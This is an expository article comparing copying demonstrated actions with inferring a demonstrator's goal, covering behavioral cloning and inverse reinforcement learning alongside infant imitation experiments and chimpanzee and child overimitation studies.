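# Copying demonstrated actions versus inferring the demonstrator's goal

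## What it means to copy an action or infer a goal

People, animals and machines can learn a task by watching someone else do it. They can copy the actions they saw, or they can work out what the actions were for and reach that goal by other means. Psychologists call these imitation and emulation, and study them in children and apes. Engineers face the same choice when they train robots and other programs on recorded behavior. Behavioral cloning fits a program to the recorded actions, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind them.

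Suppose a demonstrator carries a cup from a table to a sink that fills the whole space under a window. The direct route takes six steps, but the demonstrator takes nine, going around one patch of floor, and then puts the cup in the sink. Three learners watch. The path copier plans to walk the same nine steps and then let go of the cup. The sink learner infers that the goal was to get the cup into the sink. The window learner infers that the goal was to get the cup under the window, which fits what it saw equally well. Each learner then takes a turn with a cup.

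| The situation | Path copier | Sink learner | Window learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink now stands on the opposite wall | Lets go of the cup where the sink used to be | Puts the cup in the sink | Leaves the cup under the window, where there is no sink |
| A box blocked the straight way during the demonstration, and the box is gone | Reaches the sink with three wasted steps | Goes straight to the sink | Goes straight to the window and so, by luck, to the sink |
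| The patch of floor hides a loose board that no learner could see | Goes round the board and reaches the sink | Trips on the board | Trips on the board |

Copying does better only in the bottom row. The demonstrator took the detour because they knew the board was loose, and the path copier benefits by taking the same detour, even though it doesn't know about the board.

The window learner behaves exactly like the sink learner in the lower two rows. Only moving the sink reveals that the window learner has the wrong goal, which it pursues competently. The window is a confounded feature, meaning one that accompanied the intended goal in every demonstration the learner saw.

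### Imitation and emulation

In psychology, imitation means reproducing the form of an action. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, require that the observer learn something about how the act itself is performed, so that its own attempt is recognizably the same behavior, even if clumsy. They define emulation as an attempt to reproduce the results of the demonstrator's actions without the details of the behavior. Archaeologists who study how people passed on toolmaking call the two process copying and product copying, terms that also appear in *Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens* (2020).

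By these definitions, the path copier imitates and the other two emulate. Emulation doesn't require the observer to pick the right result, so the window learner still counts as an emulator despite picking the wrong one.

"Emulation" covers several abilities that may have little to do with each other. The psychologists Huang and Charman split it four ways, in a scheme that *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* (2014) summarizes, and the cup will do for all four:

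- In object movement re-enactment, the observer attends to the cup and makes it travel as it travelled before, perhaps by pushing it along the same route on a trolley.
- In affordance learning, the observer picks up facts about the objects, such as that a sink will hold a cup, and can use those facts in some other task.
- In end-state emulation, the sight of a cup in the sink prompts the observer to produce the same state, without reference to how the demonstrator got there.
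- In goal emulation, the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator and finds its own way to it.

Because it is very hard to show that an animal attributes goals to anyone, Whiten and colleagues also distinguish result emulation from goal emulation. In result emulation, the observer reproduces the outcome and need not have thought that the demonstrator wanted it. Only goal emulation is goal inference in the strict sense, but the two look the same as long as the demonstrator succeeds. The observer's behavior can distinguish them if the demonstrator trips halfway to the sink and drops the cup. An observer that emulates results can only reproduce the broken cup, whereas one that emulates goals can still carry its own cup to the sink.

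Horner and Whiten use causal understanding to explain why an animal that can both emulate and imitate might prefer one. An emulator has to work out the causal links in the task, because it will reach the result by a method nobody showed it. An imitator only has to copy accurately enough, and does not need to know why the method works. Emulation should therefore work better when the observer can see the causes, since it adapts to altered conditions, while imitation should work better when the observer cannot see them. The lower two rows of the table fit this argument, since all the observers could see the box but none could see the board. The argument also makes the path copier's behaviour in the middle row seem unwise, since it goes round a box that is visibly no longer there. Psychologists call this overimitation, the copying of steps that the observer can see do nothing towards the result.

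### From muscles to purposes

The path copier copies only the route. It uses its own stride and grip, and it may hold the cup in the other hand. One could fairly say that it has ignored the demonstrator's action (the particular muscle contractions) and reproduced a result (a cup that travels along a particular line). "Action" and "goal" are the ends of a scale, and most of what learners pick up lies between them.

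Neuroscientists who study how the brain responds to other people's movements use a scale of this kind. *Motor system recruitment during action observation* (2018) lists four levels: the pattern of muscle activity, the movement of the limb through space and time, the short-term aim, and the long-term purpose. For learning from demonstrations, it helps to add the movement of the object and the sub-steps of the task. In the cup example, the levels from bottom to top are then the muscles that close the hand, the cup's path, the sub-steps (lift, carry, set down), the result (cup in the sink), and the purpose, which might be a clear table.

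A robot's designers choose a level on this scale before any learning starts. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, that the training data can record the same expert behavior as low-level motor commands, high-level symbolic actions or whole trajectories. If the vocabulary of actions already contains "put the held object in the sink", and another part of the robot can find sinks, then a robot that merely copies the sequence of symbols will cope with a moved sink. It can do this without inferring a goal because the person who wrote the vocabulary already built the goal into the action.

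Inferring a goal, at the top of the scale, also has problems. Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues (2012), in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*, observe that people state goals in at least three forms: as a more abstract action (grasping a cup in order to drink), as a desired state of the world (grasping it to have a clean table), or as an object (the cup itself). These can conflict. If the demonstrator wanted a clear table, the dishwasher would do when the sink is full. In that case, the sink learner was right about the result but wrong about the purpose. The window learner made the same kind of mistake one level lower.

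Uithol and colleagues also object to the habit of assigning one goal to each action. A front-crawl swimmer's pattern of strokes and breaths makes sense only if the swimmer wants both to go fast and to breathe. Similarly, the detour in the kitchen is three steps too long if the only goal is to get the cup into the sink, but it makes sense if the demonstrator also wants to keep off a patch of floor. A learner who insists on a single goal has to dismiss the extra steps as noise, even though they were the most valuable part of the demonstration in the version with the loose board.

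### The two learning problems

"Imitation" has a wider meaning in machine learning than in psychology, where it refers only to copying. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as any attempt to learn a way of behaving from the behavior of one or more proficient agents. The survey therefore covers both methods that copy how the expert solves the task and methods that infer the goal that explains why the expert acts that way.

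We need a few terms to state the two problems exactly. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the kitchen, that means where the learner, the cup and the sink are, and what condition the floor is in. Gammelli and colleagues define a state as containing enough information that, given what the agent does from now on, knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, here taking one step in some direction or letting go of the cup. The *dynamics* are the rules by which an action in one state leads to the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *reward function* expresses a goal by giving a numerical score to each state or action. The *horizon* ($H$) is the number of steps in the task.

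The learners could not see the reason for the detour because the loose board is part of the kitchen's state but missing from the state as they perceive it.

Behavioral cloning picks a policy under which the demonstrated actions are as likely as possible. Given $n$ demonstrations, with $s_h^{(i)}$ and $a_h^{(i)}$ for the state and action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$, it solves

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi\big(a_h^{(i)} \mid s_h^{(i)}\big).$$

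The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as adjusting the policy until it gives high probability to the expert's actions in the states where the expert took them. If the demonstrator walks to the sink ten times and turns left at the edge of the patch on nine of them, a policy that can assign any probability to each action will learn a probability of 0.9 for turning left there. This is ordinary supervised learning, which predicts labels from inputs, with actions as the labels.

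The sum runs only over states that the demonstrator visited, so a policy's behavior in a kitchen with the sink on the opposite wall does not affect it. A cloned policy will still do something there, and what it does depends on how the fitted function happens to extend beyond its data. The path copier is the crudest form of cloning. A policy that takes the sink's position as an input and has trained on demonstrations from many kitchens may well walk to the new sink, but the training objective does not determine whether it will.

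Inverse reinforcement learning searches over reward functions instead. It needs a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would behave, and then it picks the reward that makes the demonstrations likely:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(\tau^{(i)} \mid r\big), \qquad p(\tau \mid r) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\Big).$$

Here $\tau^{(i)}$ is the full sequence of states and actions in demonstration $i$. The expression on the right is one common model of the demonstrator, which Gammelli and colleagues give for a world without chance events. Under this model, the demonstrator is more likely to take a course of action the higher its total reward, but can still make imperfect choices. Once the learner has inferred a reward function, it plans, or trains a policy, to collect as much reward as it can in whatever situation it meets.

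Behavior cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both maximize the probability of whole demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that this holds for cloning because the dynamics contribute a factor that is the same for every policy. Cloning can choose any policy that makes the demonstrations likely, while inverse reinforcement learning considers only behavior that some reward would explain. That restriction makes it possible to predict behavior in states the demonstrator never entered.

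Suppose the kitchen has only the two routes, and the reward is 10 for a cup in the sink, less 1 for every step. The straight route then totals 4 and the detour 1, so the model gives the detour a probability of $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{4})$, or about 5 percent. A learner who considers only this reward must treat the demonstrator as a bit careless. If stepping on the patch also carries a penalty of 5, the straight route falls to −1 while the detour stays at 1, and the detour's probability rises to about 88 percent. A learner that allows for such penalties will infer that something is wrong with the patch, without ever seeing the board, and will walk round it. Goal inference therefore fails in the bottom row of the table only when the learner considers too few possible goals, as the sink learner did by considering only where the cup ended up.

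The same arithmetic cannot rule out the window learner's goal, because replacing "cup in the sink" with "cup under the window" leaves every total and probability unchanged. More generally, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not single out the expert's reward. If the learner requires only that the demonstrated behavior be among the best available, a reward of zero everywhere qualifies, since all behavior is then equally good. The likelihood formula does eliminate that solution here (zero reward would give the detour only 50 percent), but it still scores the sink and window goals equally.

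More demonstrations in the same kitchen would not distinguish the two rewards either. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations carry no information about the reward in states that nobody can reach. The two rewards differ only in states where the cup is under the window and outside the sink, and nobody can reach those states because the sink fills the space under the window. The learner can resolve this by watching the demonstrator somewhere else. Villin and colleagues report from earlier theoretical work that, under standard assumptions, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to settle the ambiguity. For the cup, a single demonstration with the sink on the opposite wall would be enough.

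Villin and colleagues argue for inferring rewards because a reward can in principle transfer to new dynamics, while a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it trained on. But a reward that transfers can still be wrong, as the window learner's is, and a learner will find the loose board's penalty only if it looks for it. So a claim that one kind of learner generalizes better means little until we know what it had to generalize to. For any experiment, with apes or with robots, we should ask what changed between the demonstration and the test, and which learner coped. Sometimes nothing changed. The kitchen with the loose board is the same on both days, and the sink learner trips because it leaves the only route that anyone had shown to be safe.

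## Infants who switch on a lamp with the forehead

Infants, too, have to decide which of an adult's odd-looking steps to copy. Developmental psychologists have studied how they decide, mostly by having an adult switch on a lamp with their forehead.

The task comes from Andrew Meltzoff's *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (1988), a study of memory in 14-month-olds. An adult leaned forward from the waist and touched the top of a box with his forehead, and a bulb inside lit up. He did this three times while the infant watched from out of reach. A week later, the infant got the box for 20 seconds. Eight of the 12 infants touched it with their foreheads or strained to within about 10 centimeters of it. None of the 24 control infants did. Half of them had never seen the box, and the other half had seen the adult hold its sides while he lit it with a hidden foot switch. So seeing the box light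 up isn't enough to make an infant touch it with their forehead.

An emulator would surely have used a hand, but Meltzoff did not report whether any infants did. He had also disconnected the bulb for the second visit, so an infant who tried a hand first would have got no light and had another reason to try the head.

### Finishing what the adult could not

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Meltzoff directly tested whether 18-month-olds could infer an adult's goal from failed attempts. He used five unfamiliar toys and divided 40 children into four groups of ten. One group saw an adult succeed, for instance in pulling a toy dumbbell apart or lowering a string of beads into a cylinder. Another group saw him try and fail every time, so that his hand slipped off the dumbbell and the beads fell outside the cylinder. A third group saw him handle the toys for just as long with no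 apparent aim, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

The children who had seen only failures produced the intended result in 40 of 50 trials, about as often as those who had seen it done (38 of 50). The rate was 20 percent after the adult handled the toy aimlessly and 24 percent with no demonstration. The children didn't seem to find the answer by chance, since they took about five seconds from first touching the toy, compared with four for those who had seen the adult succeed. They could not have found it by extending the movement they saw, because the adult missed in a different direction each time and continuing any of those movements would have led to another miss. When a child's own hands occasionally slipped off the dumbbell, the child pulled harder.

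Children of the same age copied pointless movements when the demonstration had no apparent goal. Nine of the ten who had watched the aimless handling copied at least one of its arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Only two of the other 30 children made any such movement.

In a further experiment, 30 children watched a person's hand slip off the dumbbell and 30 watched a mechanical device with pincers do the same. Afterwards, 60 percent of the first group pulled the toy apart, compared with 10 percent of the second. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age attribute goals to people but not to things. That may be right, but no group saw the device succeed, so the children may not have treated a machine as something to learn from. Meltzoff also acknowledged that the children who watched the person may have understood that the act had a goal without imagining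 an intention in the adult's mind, since either would be enough for a child to reach a result that nobody had shown them.

Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues report in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (2006) that other researchers replicated the main result with infants aged 18 and 15 months, but not with 12-month-olds.

### Why didn't she use her hands?

Since 18-month-olds can infer the goal of a clumsy movement, it is odd that 14-month-olds copy an adult who switches on a light with his head. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suggested that the younger infants were also reasoning about goals. Meltzoff's adult used his head even though both hands were free, so the infants may have inferred that using the head was somehow better.

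To test this, they repeated the procedure, but the adult first pretended to be cold and asked for a blanket. For one group of 14-month-olds, she let it hang from her shoulders, with her hands free and in view. For the other, she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times, in the same way for both groups. A week later, the infants were given a working lamp. Of those who had seen her hands free, 69 percent (9 of 13) used their heads, compared with 21 percent (3 of 14) of those who had seen her hands occupied. An earlier conference paper with the full procedure, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2001), gives 75 and 27 percent, but its counts of infants match the later percentages.

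Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*, and their explanation runs as follows:

1. The infant sees what the adult is trying to achieve, which is a lit lamp.
2. The infant assumes that people reach their goals by the most efficient action open to them.
3. A hand would be easier than a forehead, so the infant considers what could have kept the adult from using her hands.
4. If she was holding a blanket, the blanket explains the head. The infant has no blanket to hold, so the infant's own best action is to press with a hand.
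5. If her hands were free, nothing explains the head. The infant concludes that it must have some advantage, and tries it.

The assumption of efficiency, which researchers later built into formal models of goal inference, came from experiments that measured how long infants looked. Infants aged 9 and 12 months watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, as though the needless jump surprised them.

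A learner who followed these five steps would succeed in two versions of the kitchen where simpler learners fail. In one, a box explains the detour, so the learner would walk straight to the sink once somebody had moved the box. In the other, the detour goes round a loose board and nothing visible explains it, so the learner would copy the detour. If infants reason like this, they have a sensible rule for deciding when to copy.

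All 27 infants pressed the lamp with a hand at some point, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand. Those nine knew that the easy way worked, so a preference for efficient action cannot explain why they went on to use the head. Gergely and colleagues guessed that the infants were either trying to find out what was special about the head or reminding the adult of her funny trick.

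Király and Gergely later conceded that their idea that infants reason rationally was essentially unfalsifiable, because they had counted both copying and not copying as evidence for it. That is a little harsh on the original experiment, since equal rates of copying in the two groups would have counted against the idea. But step 5 does allow an infant to copy almost anything, because the infant can assume "there must be some reason" for any action.

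Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, objected that the five steps demand too much of a one-year-old. The infant must know what another person is able to do, map that person's body onto their own, and think about what the person could have done instead. Paulus argued that infants have none of these abilities so early. For the first, he cited an experiment in which children of two and a half had trouble choosing which of two people was physically able to help, such as a tall person or a small one when the object was in a high cupboard. This seems weak evidence about the lamp task, because noticing that someone's hands are full is much easier than picking a suitable helper.

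Schwier and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task without a blanket or any unusual use of the body. An adult made a toy dog approach a little house and jump in through the chimney. For half of the 32 infants, all aged 12 months, the door was locked, so the dog had no other way in. For the rest, it was open. The door was always open when the infants took their turn. Of those who had seen the dog ignore an open door, 81 percent used the chimney at least once, compared with 44 percent of those who had seen a locked one. Rational imitation predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference came almost entirely from the second trial, after the infants had watched the whole demonstration again. The two groups did not differ reliably on the first trial.

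### A blanket is also something to look at

Infants may take in less of what a woman does with her head if they are staring at the blanket strangely wrapped around her up to the neck. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) tested this with 58 infants. They repeated the two original conditions and replicated the result, with 71 percent of infants copying the head action when the woman's hands were free and 29 percent when her hands held the blanket.

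They then added a condition in which the adult wore the blanket while she played with the infant for five minutes by kicking a ball, so that the sight was no longer new when she bent down to the lamp. If infants reason about constraints, they should copy the head touch as rarely as before or even less, because they had five minutes to see that her hands were busy. But 73 percent copied it, as many as when her hands were free.

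Beisert and colleagues also tried to lower copying by placing two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction while the adult's hands were free. Copying fell to 53 percent, but with 15 infants in the group, chance could easily produce a drop of that size. The rate did not differ reliably from the rate in either of the original conditions. The Max Planck Society still described the drop as considerable in its announcement of the work, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012).

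The case for distraction therefore rests mainly on the warm-up result, which is strong because it went the opposite way from what rational imitation predicts. But five minutes of play with someone who never uses her hands could also teach an infant that the game is to do things without hands. An infant who had learned that would copy the head touch for a reason unrelated to distraction.

Bekkering, who co-wrote the 2002 study, had by then proposed a different explanation, *motor resonance*, with Markus Paulus and two other colleagues. On this view, seeing an action activates the observer's own motor program for it if the observer can do the action in a similar posture. Infants who bend down to a lamp put their hands on the table for balance, as did the adult with free hands but not the adult in the blanket. The model's other condition, which Buttelmann and Zmyj describe in their 2012 commentary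 *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, is that the action must have a visible effect.

Paulus and colleagues published their test in 2011, and Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues describe it in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017). In one condition the adult rested her hands on the table with a ball in each. In another her hands were free and she held them in the air. Infants copied her when she held the balls but not when her hands were in the air. The posture account predicts this result, whereas reasoning about constraints predicts the opposite. In a later experiment the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could lean to it without supporting themselves, and the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared.

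Posture cannot explain Beisert's warm-up condition, in which most infants copied the adult even though she was holding the blanket and her posture did not match theirs. Beisert and colleagues argue that distraction also explains the 2011 results, because raised hands are distracting, whereas the balls were less so because the infants had already seen the adult play with them. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact, and it is easy to find something distracting in any condition where infants copied less. The distraction account needs an independent measure of what infants were looking at.

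### Showing an infant, or letting them see

In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) kept the assumption of efficiency but no longer held that it could explain copying by itself. They added the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that infants treat eye contact, their own name and similar signals as signs that an adult is about to teach them something. An infant who expects a lesson will accept an inefficient action as part of it. When the adult's hands are occupied, the infant learns that touching the lamp turns it on. When the hands are free, the infant also learns that one is supposed to touch it with the head. On this account, infants press with a hand and then use the head as well because they have learned both things. Király and colleagues attribute overimitation in older children to the same willingness to learn customs whose purpose is unclear.

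If they are right, the effect of the blanket should disappear when nobody is teaching. They assigned 69 14-month-old infants to four groups. Half saw the usual demonstration, with the adult calling the infant's name and making eye contact. The others were playing on the floor about two meters away when a woman walked in, rang a buzzer to get their attention, lit the lamp with her head, and left without looking at them. Of the infants the adult addressed, 65 percent copied the head touch after seeing free hands and 24 percent after seeing occupied hands. Among those not addressed, the blanket made no reliable difference.

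Neither distraction nor posture obviously predicts that result, because the blanket and the posture were the same whether or not the adult spoke to the infant. Total looking time also did not differ between infants who copied and infants who didn't, but an infant can look toward the adult for 34 seconds and spend most of that time looking at her blanket.

The authors also claim that infants copied the odd action only after a communicative demonstration, but this is harder to accept. Their counts and those Heimann and colleagues give for the same experiment imply that about 13 of the 35 infants whom nobody addressed still used their heads, compared with 15 of the 34 whom the adult did address. In Meltzoff's control groups, none of the 24 infants did. So infants seem to copy an odd action quite often even when no one is teaching them. Without the teaching signals, though, it no longer made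 a difference whether the adult's hands were free or occupied.

A follow-up with 45 infants tested whether they copy just to be friendly. Infants copied about as often when only their parent was in the room as when the demonstrator sat opposite them. They copied much less when the adult had stopped two centimeters short of the lamp and it had stayed dark, despite plenty of eye contact. Infants apparently need to see an action achieve something before they will copy it.

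The infants' copies were imprecise. Of the 28 infants in the main experiment who used their heads, only three made first contact with the forehead. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, and eight came close without touching the lamp. These infants had copied something between the exact movement and its purpose, roughly "touch it with your head", and worked out the movement for themselves. This fits poorly with motor resonance, which should produce a closer match.

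### When the blanket made no difference

Heimann and colleagues ran the lamp task with 63 children, 30 in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. They expected to find the usual effect of the blanket but did not.

| Experiment | Used the head after seeing free hands | Used the head after seeing occupied hands | Delay before the infant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | One week |
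| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | None |
| Király and colleagues, infants whom the adult addressed | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 10 minutes |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | About 28 minutes |
| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | About 10 minutes |

Their experimenter did not shiver or say that she was cold, and they suggest that infants may need such cues to understand why someone is clutching a blanket. That would reconcile their result with rational imitation, because an unexplained blanket doesn't give her a good reason for not using her hands. It would not help the rival accounts, because the blanket distracts infants and keeps her hands off the table with or without those cues.

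Heimann and colleagues tested only 26 children in one condition and 37 in the other, so they could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points, but were very unlikely to miss one of 48 points, as found in the 2002 experiment. Simply adding up the rows of the table gives 60 percent copying when the demonstrator's hands were free and 34 percent when they were occupied. The blanket therefore probably has an effect, but a smaller and less dependable one than the original figures suggest.

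The evidence against the 2002 explanation is stronger than the evidence for any replacement. The warm-up and the balls both produced the opposite of what it predicts, and two of its three authors have revised it. Distraction explains the blanket results slightly better than the alternatives do, but only one group of 15 infants clearly supports it. It doesn't explain Heimann's results or the infants who ignored the blanket when nobody addressed them. The dog and chimney results still give some support to the idea that infants discount an action when they can see what forced it. Choosing between these accounts with any confidence would require a much larger experiment that separately varied the warm-up, the teaching signals and the talk of being cold.

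## Puzzle boxes: chimpanzees drop useless steps and children keep them

The infants who lit a lamp with their foreheads were copying an action that worked. By the age of three or four, children also copy steps that they can see do nothing, while chimpanzees usually leave these steps out. Horner and Whiten found this difference by showing both species how to get a reward out of the same kind of box.

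The plastic box had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and another in the front, covered by a small door. The reward lay in a tube behind the front hole. The top hole led only to a barrier that kept any tool away from the tube. A demonstrator tapped the bolt with a metal stick, removed it and poked the stick into the top hole. She then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Observers could see that her actions on the top were useless if the box was clear, but not if it was opaque.

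The participants were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six, living in a Ugandan sanctuary, and 16 children aged three and four from Scottish nurseries. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. They watched three demonstrations before their first turn and one more before each of the next two, then did the same with the other box. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

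| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| 6 chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% (opaque) | 6% (clear) |
| 6 chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% (clear) | 8% (opaque) |
| 8 children, opaque box first | 71% (opaque) | 80% (clear) |
| 8 children, clear box first | 75% (clear) | 80% (opaque) |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless steps, then mostly dropped them once they could see inside. Judging by the test statistic, all six used the top hole less with the clear box. Those that started with the clear box largely ignored the top hole from their first turn. The children put the stick into the top hole most of the time whichever box they had, and the small differences between their medians could easily be due to chance.

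Both of the chimpanzees' choices make sense. Suppose an observer thinks that a step has a probability $p$ of being necessary. Performing it costs $c$, and leaving it out when it is necessary costs $L$. Copying the step is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

If the step takes three seconds and a failed attempt would waste a minute, copying the step saves time on average whenever $p$, the probability that it is needed, is above 5 percent. Someone watching the opaque box has only seen the reward come out after the whole routine, and the poke into the top might well release something, so $p$ is easily that high. With the clear box, anyone who understands barriers can see the stick stop short of the tube, so $p$ is close to zero and it is better to go straight to the front. Because copying is reasonable with the opaque box, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies,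 do not count what either species did with that box as overimitation.

The chimpanzees seemed to understand barriers. In a later test they chose between two rakes, one of which would have hit a transparent panel before it reached the food. They picked the right rake in a median of 75 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Horner and Whiten cite earlier work showing that children of this age can also tell which changes to an apparatus matter, so a simple lack of causal knowledge is unlikely to explain why the children did worse.

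The children copied the useless steps even when the experimenter was out of the room, so they were not just showing off to her. In a pilot study, children had told her that the game was about copying. In the main experiment she therefore told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, left the room, and filmed them with a hidden camera. Before calling her in, the children typically put the bolt and the door back, which hid what they had done.

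Each median comes from six chimpanzees or eight children, enough to show a contrast as large as the one on the clear box but too few to settle finer questions. For instance, Horner and Whiten suggest that the chimpanzees that started with the clear box remembered what was inside when they moved on to the opaque one, because their use of the top hole did not rise significantly. But three of those six animals did use it more and the other three did not change, and the test could not have given a significant result with only three animals changing.

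### Learning where to poke

Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes. In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) therefore object that Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees may have learned only where to poke and used a movement they already knew.

The chimpanzees did match one detail of the demonstration. Those who had seen the demonstrator lift the door lifted it in a median of 96 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for those who had seen her slide it. But they could have done this by copying how the door moved (object movement re-enactment), without attending to her hand. This is a good objection to the claim that chimpanzees imitate in the strict sense. It matters less for whether they copy a routine or work out what it is for, because they still kept or dropped the useless step according to whether they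 could see that it was useless.

Tennie and colleagues compared 36 great apes with 74 two-year-olds, using several puzzle boxes that each opened in two ways. Some observers saw a full demonstration, some saw only an attempt, and some saw only the end state. The children learned something from all three on their first try. The apes showed some copying only when the researchers averaged over repeated trials.

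In *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, Clay and Tennie used hand gestures that moved no object, so an observer could reproduce them only by copying the action itself. In one version, the demonstrator rubbed a small wooden box with the back of a hand and then rotated a wrist in the air beside it. In the other, the demonstrator traced a cross on the box with a finger and then followed the groove around its sides. The demonstrator then opened the box in the ordinary way. Observers got an identical-looking box that could not be opened.

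The 77 children were aged three to five. Five refused to take part, 53 saw the gestures, and 19 saw the box opened without them. Of the 53, 42 copied at least one gesture, always before trying to pry the box open. None of the 19 made any of the gestures, and neither did any of the 46 bonobos who had seen them. The bonobos pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box instead.

The locked box makes the bonobos' result more striking, because once force had failed, the gestures were the obvious thing left to try and would have taken a few seconds. Clay and Tennie acknowledge that the bonobos may have been unable or merely unwilling to copy the gestures. The demonstrator was also human, which might put off a bonobo more than it would a child, though Clay and Tennie point out that chimpanzees in earlier studies did not copy novel actions from other chimpanzees either. A later review, *Empirical challenges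 from the comparative and developmental literature*, criticizes several claims about what sets humans apart from apes, but agrees that nobody has yet shown apes copying visibly useless steps.

### Telling children to skip the silly steps

Horner and Whiten thought the children may have copied the useless steps because the demonstrator seemed to be doing them on purpose, even if the children could see that the steps had no effect. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), who coined the term "overimitation", proposed in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that children come to believe the steps are necessary. On their account, a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically takes every action to be part of how the object works. If so, children should copy useless steps even when they are trying not to.

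The researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He praised children who said the feather had been unnecessary. The children then watched him get a toy turtle out of a largely transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step. He told them to get it out however they wanted and left the room. They performed the useless step far more often than children who had not seen him do it. On one of the three objects, their odds of performing it were 147 times as high. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

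The experimenter then told the children that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall reliably on two of the objects. It fell on the third, but the useless steps were still four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. Another 29 children were warned that he might do something "silly and extra" and told to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as children who had not been warned.

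However, the children who copied a useless step didn't always copy the exact movement. One such step was to rotate a wire basket. When the experimenter turned it by an awkwardly placed handle, 78 percent of the children who copied the step found an easier way to turn the basket.

Lyons, Young and Keil also found a case where the copying stopped. They built an object in two halves, and the experimenter did something useless to one half before taking the turtle out of the other. Children often copied the useless action when a connector joined the halves, but when the halves stood apart, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The researchers argue that even young babies expect objects to affect each other only by touching, so the children could not form the false belief. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that children will copy anything an adult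 does. But the comparison involved only 29 children, and a separate half may look like a different toy, unrelated to finding the turtle.

In a follow-up, *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011) report that children keep copying even when it loses them time in a race, but that the effect depends on the adult's actions being intentional. However, the children may have thought the extra steps were part of the rules.

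### Why copy a step that does nothing?

A child who copies a useless step may be overestimating $p$, the probability that it is necessary. Alternatively, copying may bring some benefit $b$ of its own, in which case it is worthwhile when

$$pL + b > c.$$

The main explanations of overimitation differ in which of these terms they appeal to, and so in what should make the copying stop.

| Explanation | Why the child copies | When copying should fall |
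|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | $p$ seems high, because an adult did the step on purpose | When the child recognizes that the step is useless |
| Norm | $b$ is the value of doing the thing properly | When the child is doing a different activity with other rules |
| Affiliation | $b$ is the value of being like the demonstrator or pleasing them | When the demonstrator is absent or means little to the child |
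| Default under uncertainty | $p$ is low, but $c$ is lower still | When the child learns another way, or the step becomes expensive |

The theory that children copy useless actions because they mistakenly think them necessary does not explain copying with familiar objects well. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used objects that the children already knew, and 62 percent of the children still copied a useless action at least once. Older children copied more, although they should have been less confused. Children who copied an action also rated it as sillier than children who did not copy it. They gave the ratings afterwards, so performing the action may have made it seem sillier, but they clearly did not think it was necessary. Lyons, Young and Keil apply the mistaken-belief explanation only to unfamiliar objects, where it remains plausible. It is also plausible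 for Horner and Whiten's box, because the demonstrator used the same stick for the useless hole and the useful one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an earlier experiment in which children copied less when the useless step involved a different tool, and suggests that a tool that works in one step may make the other step look functional too.

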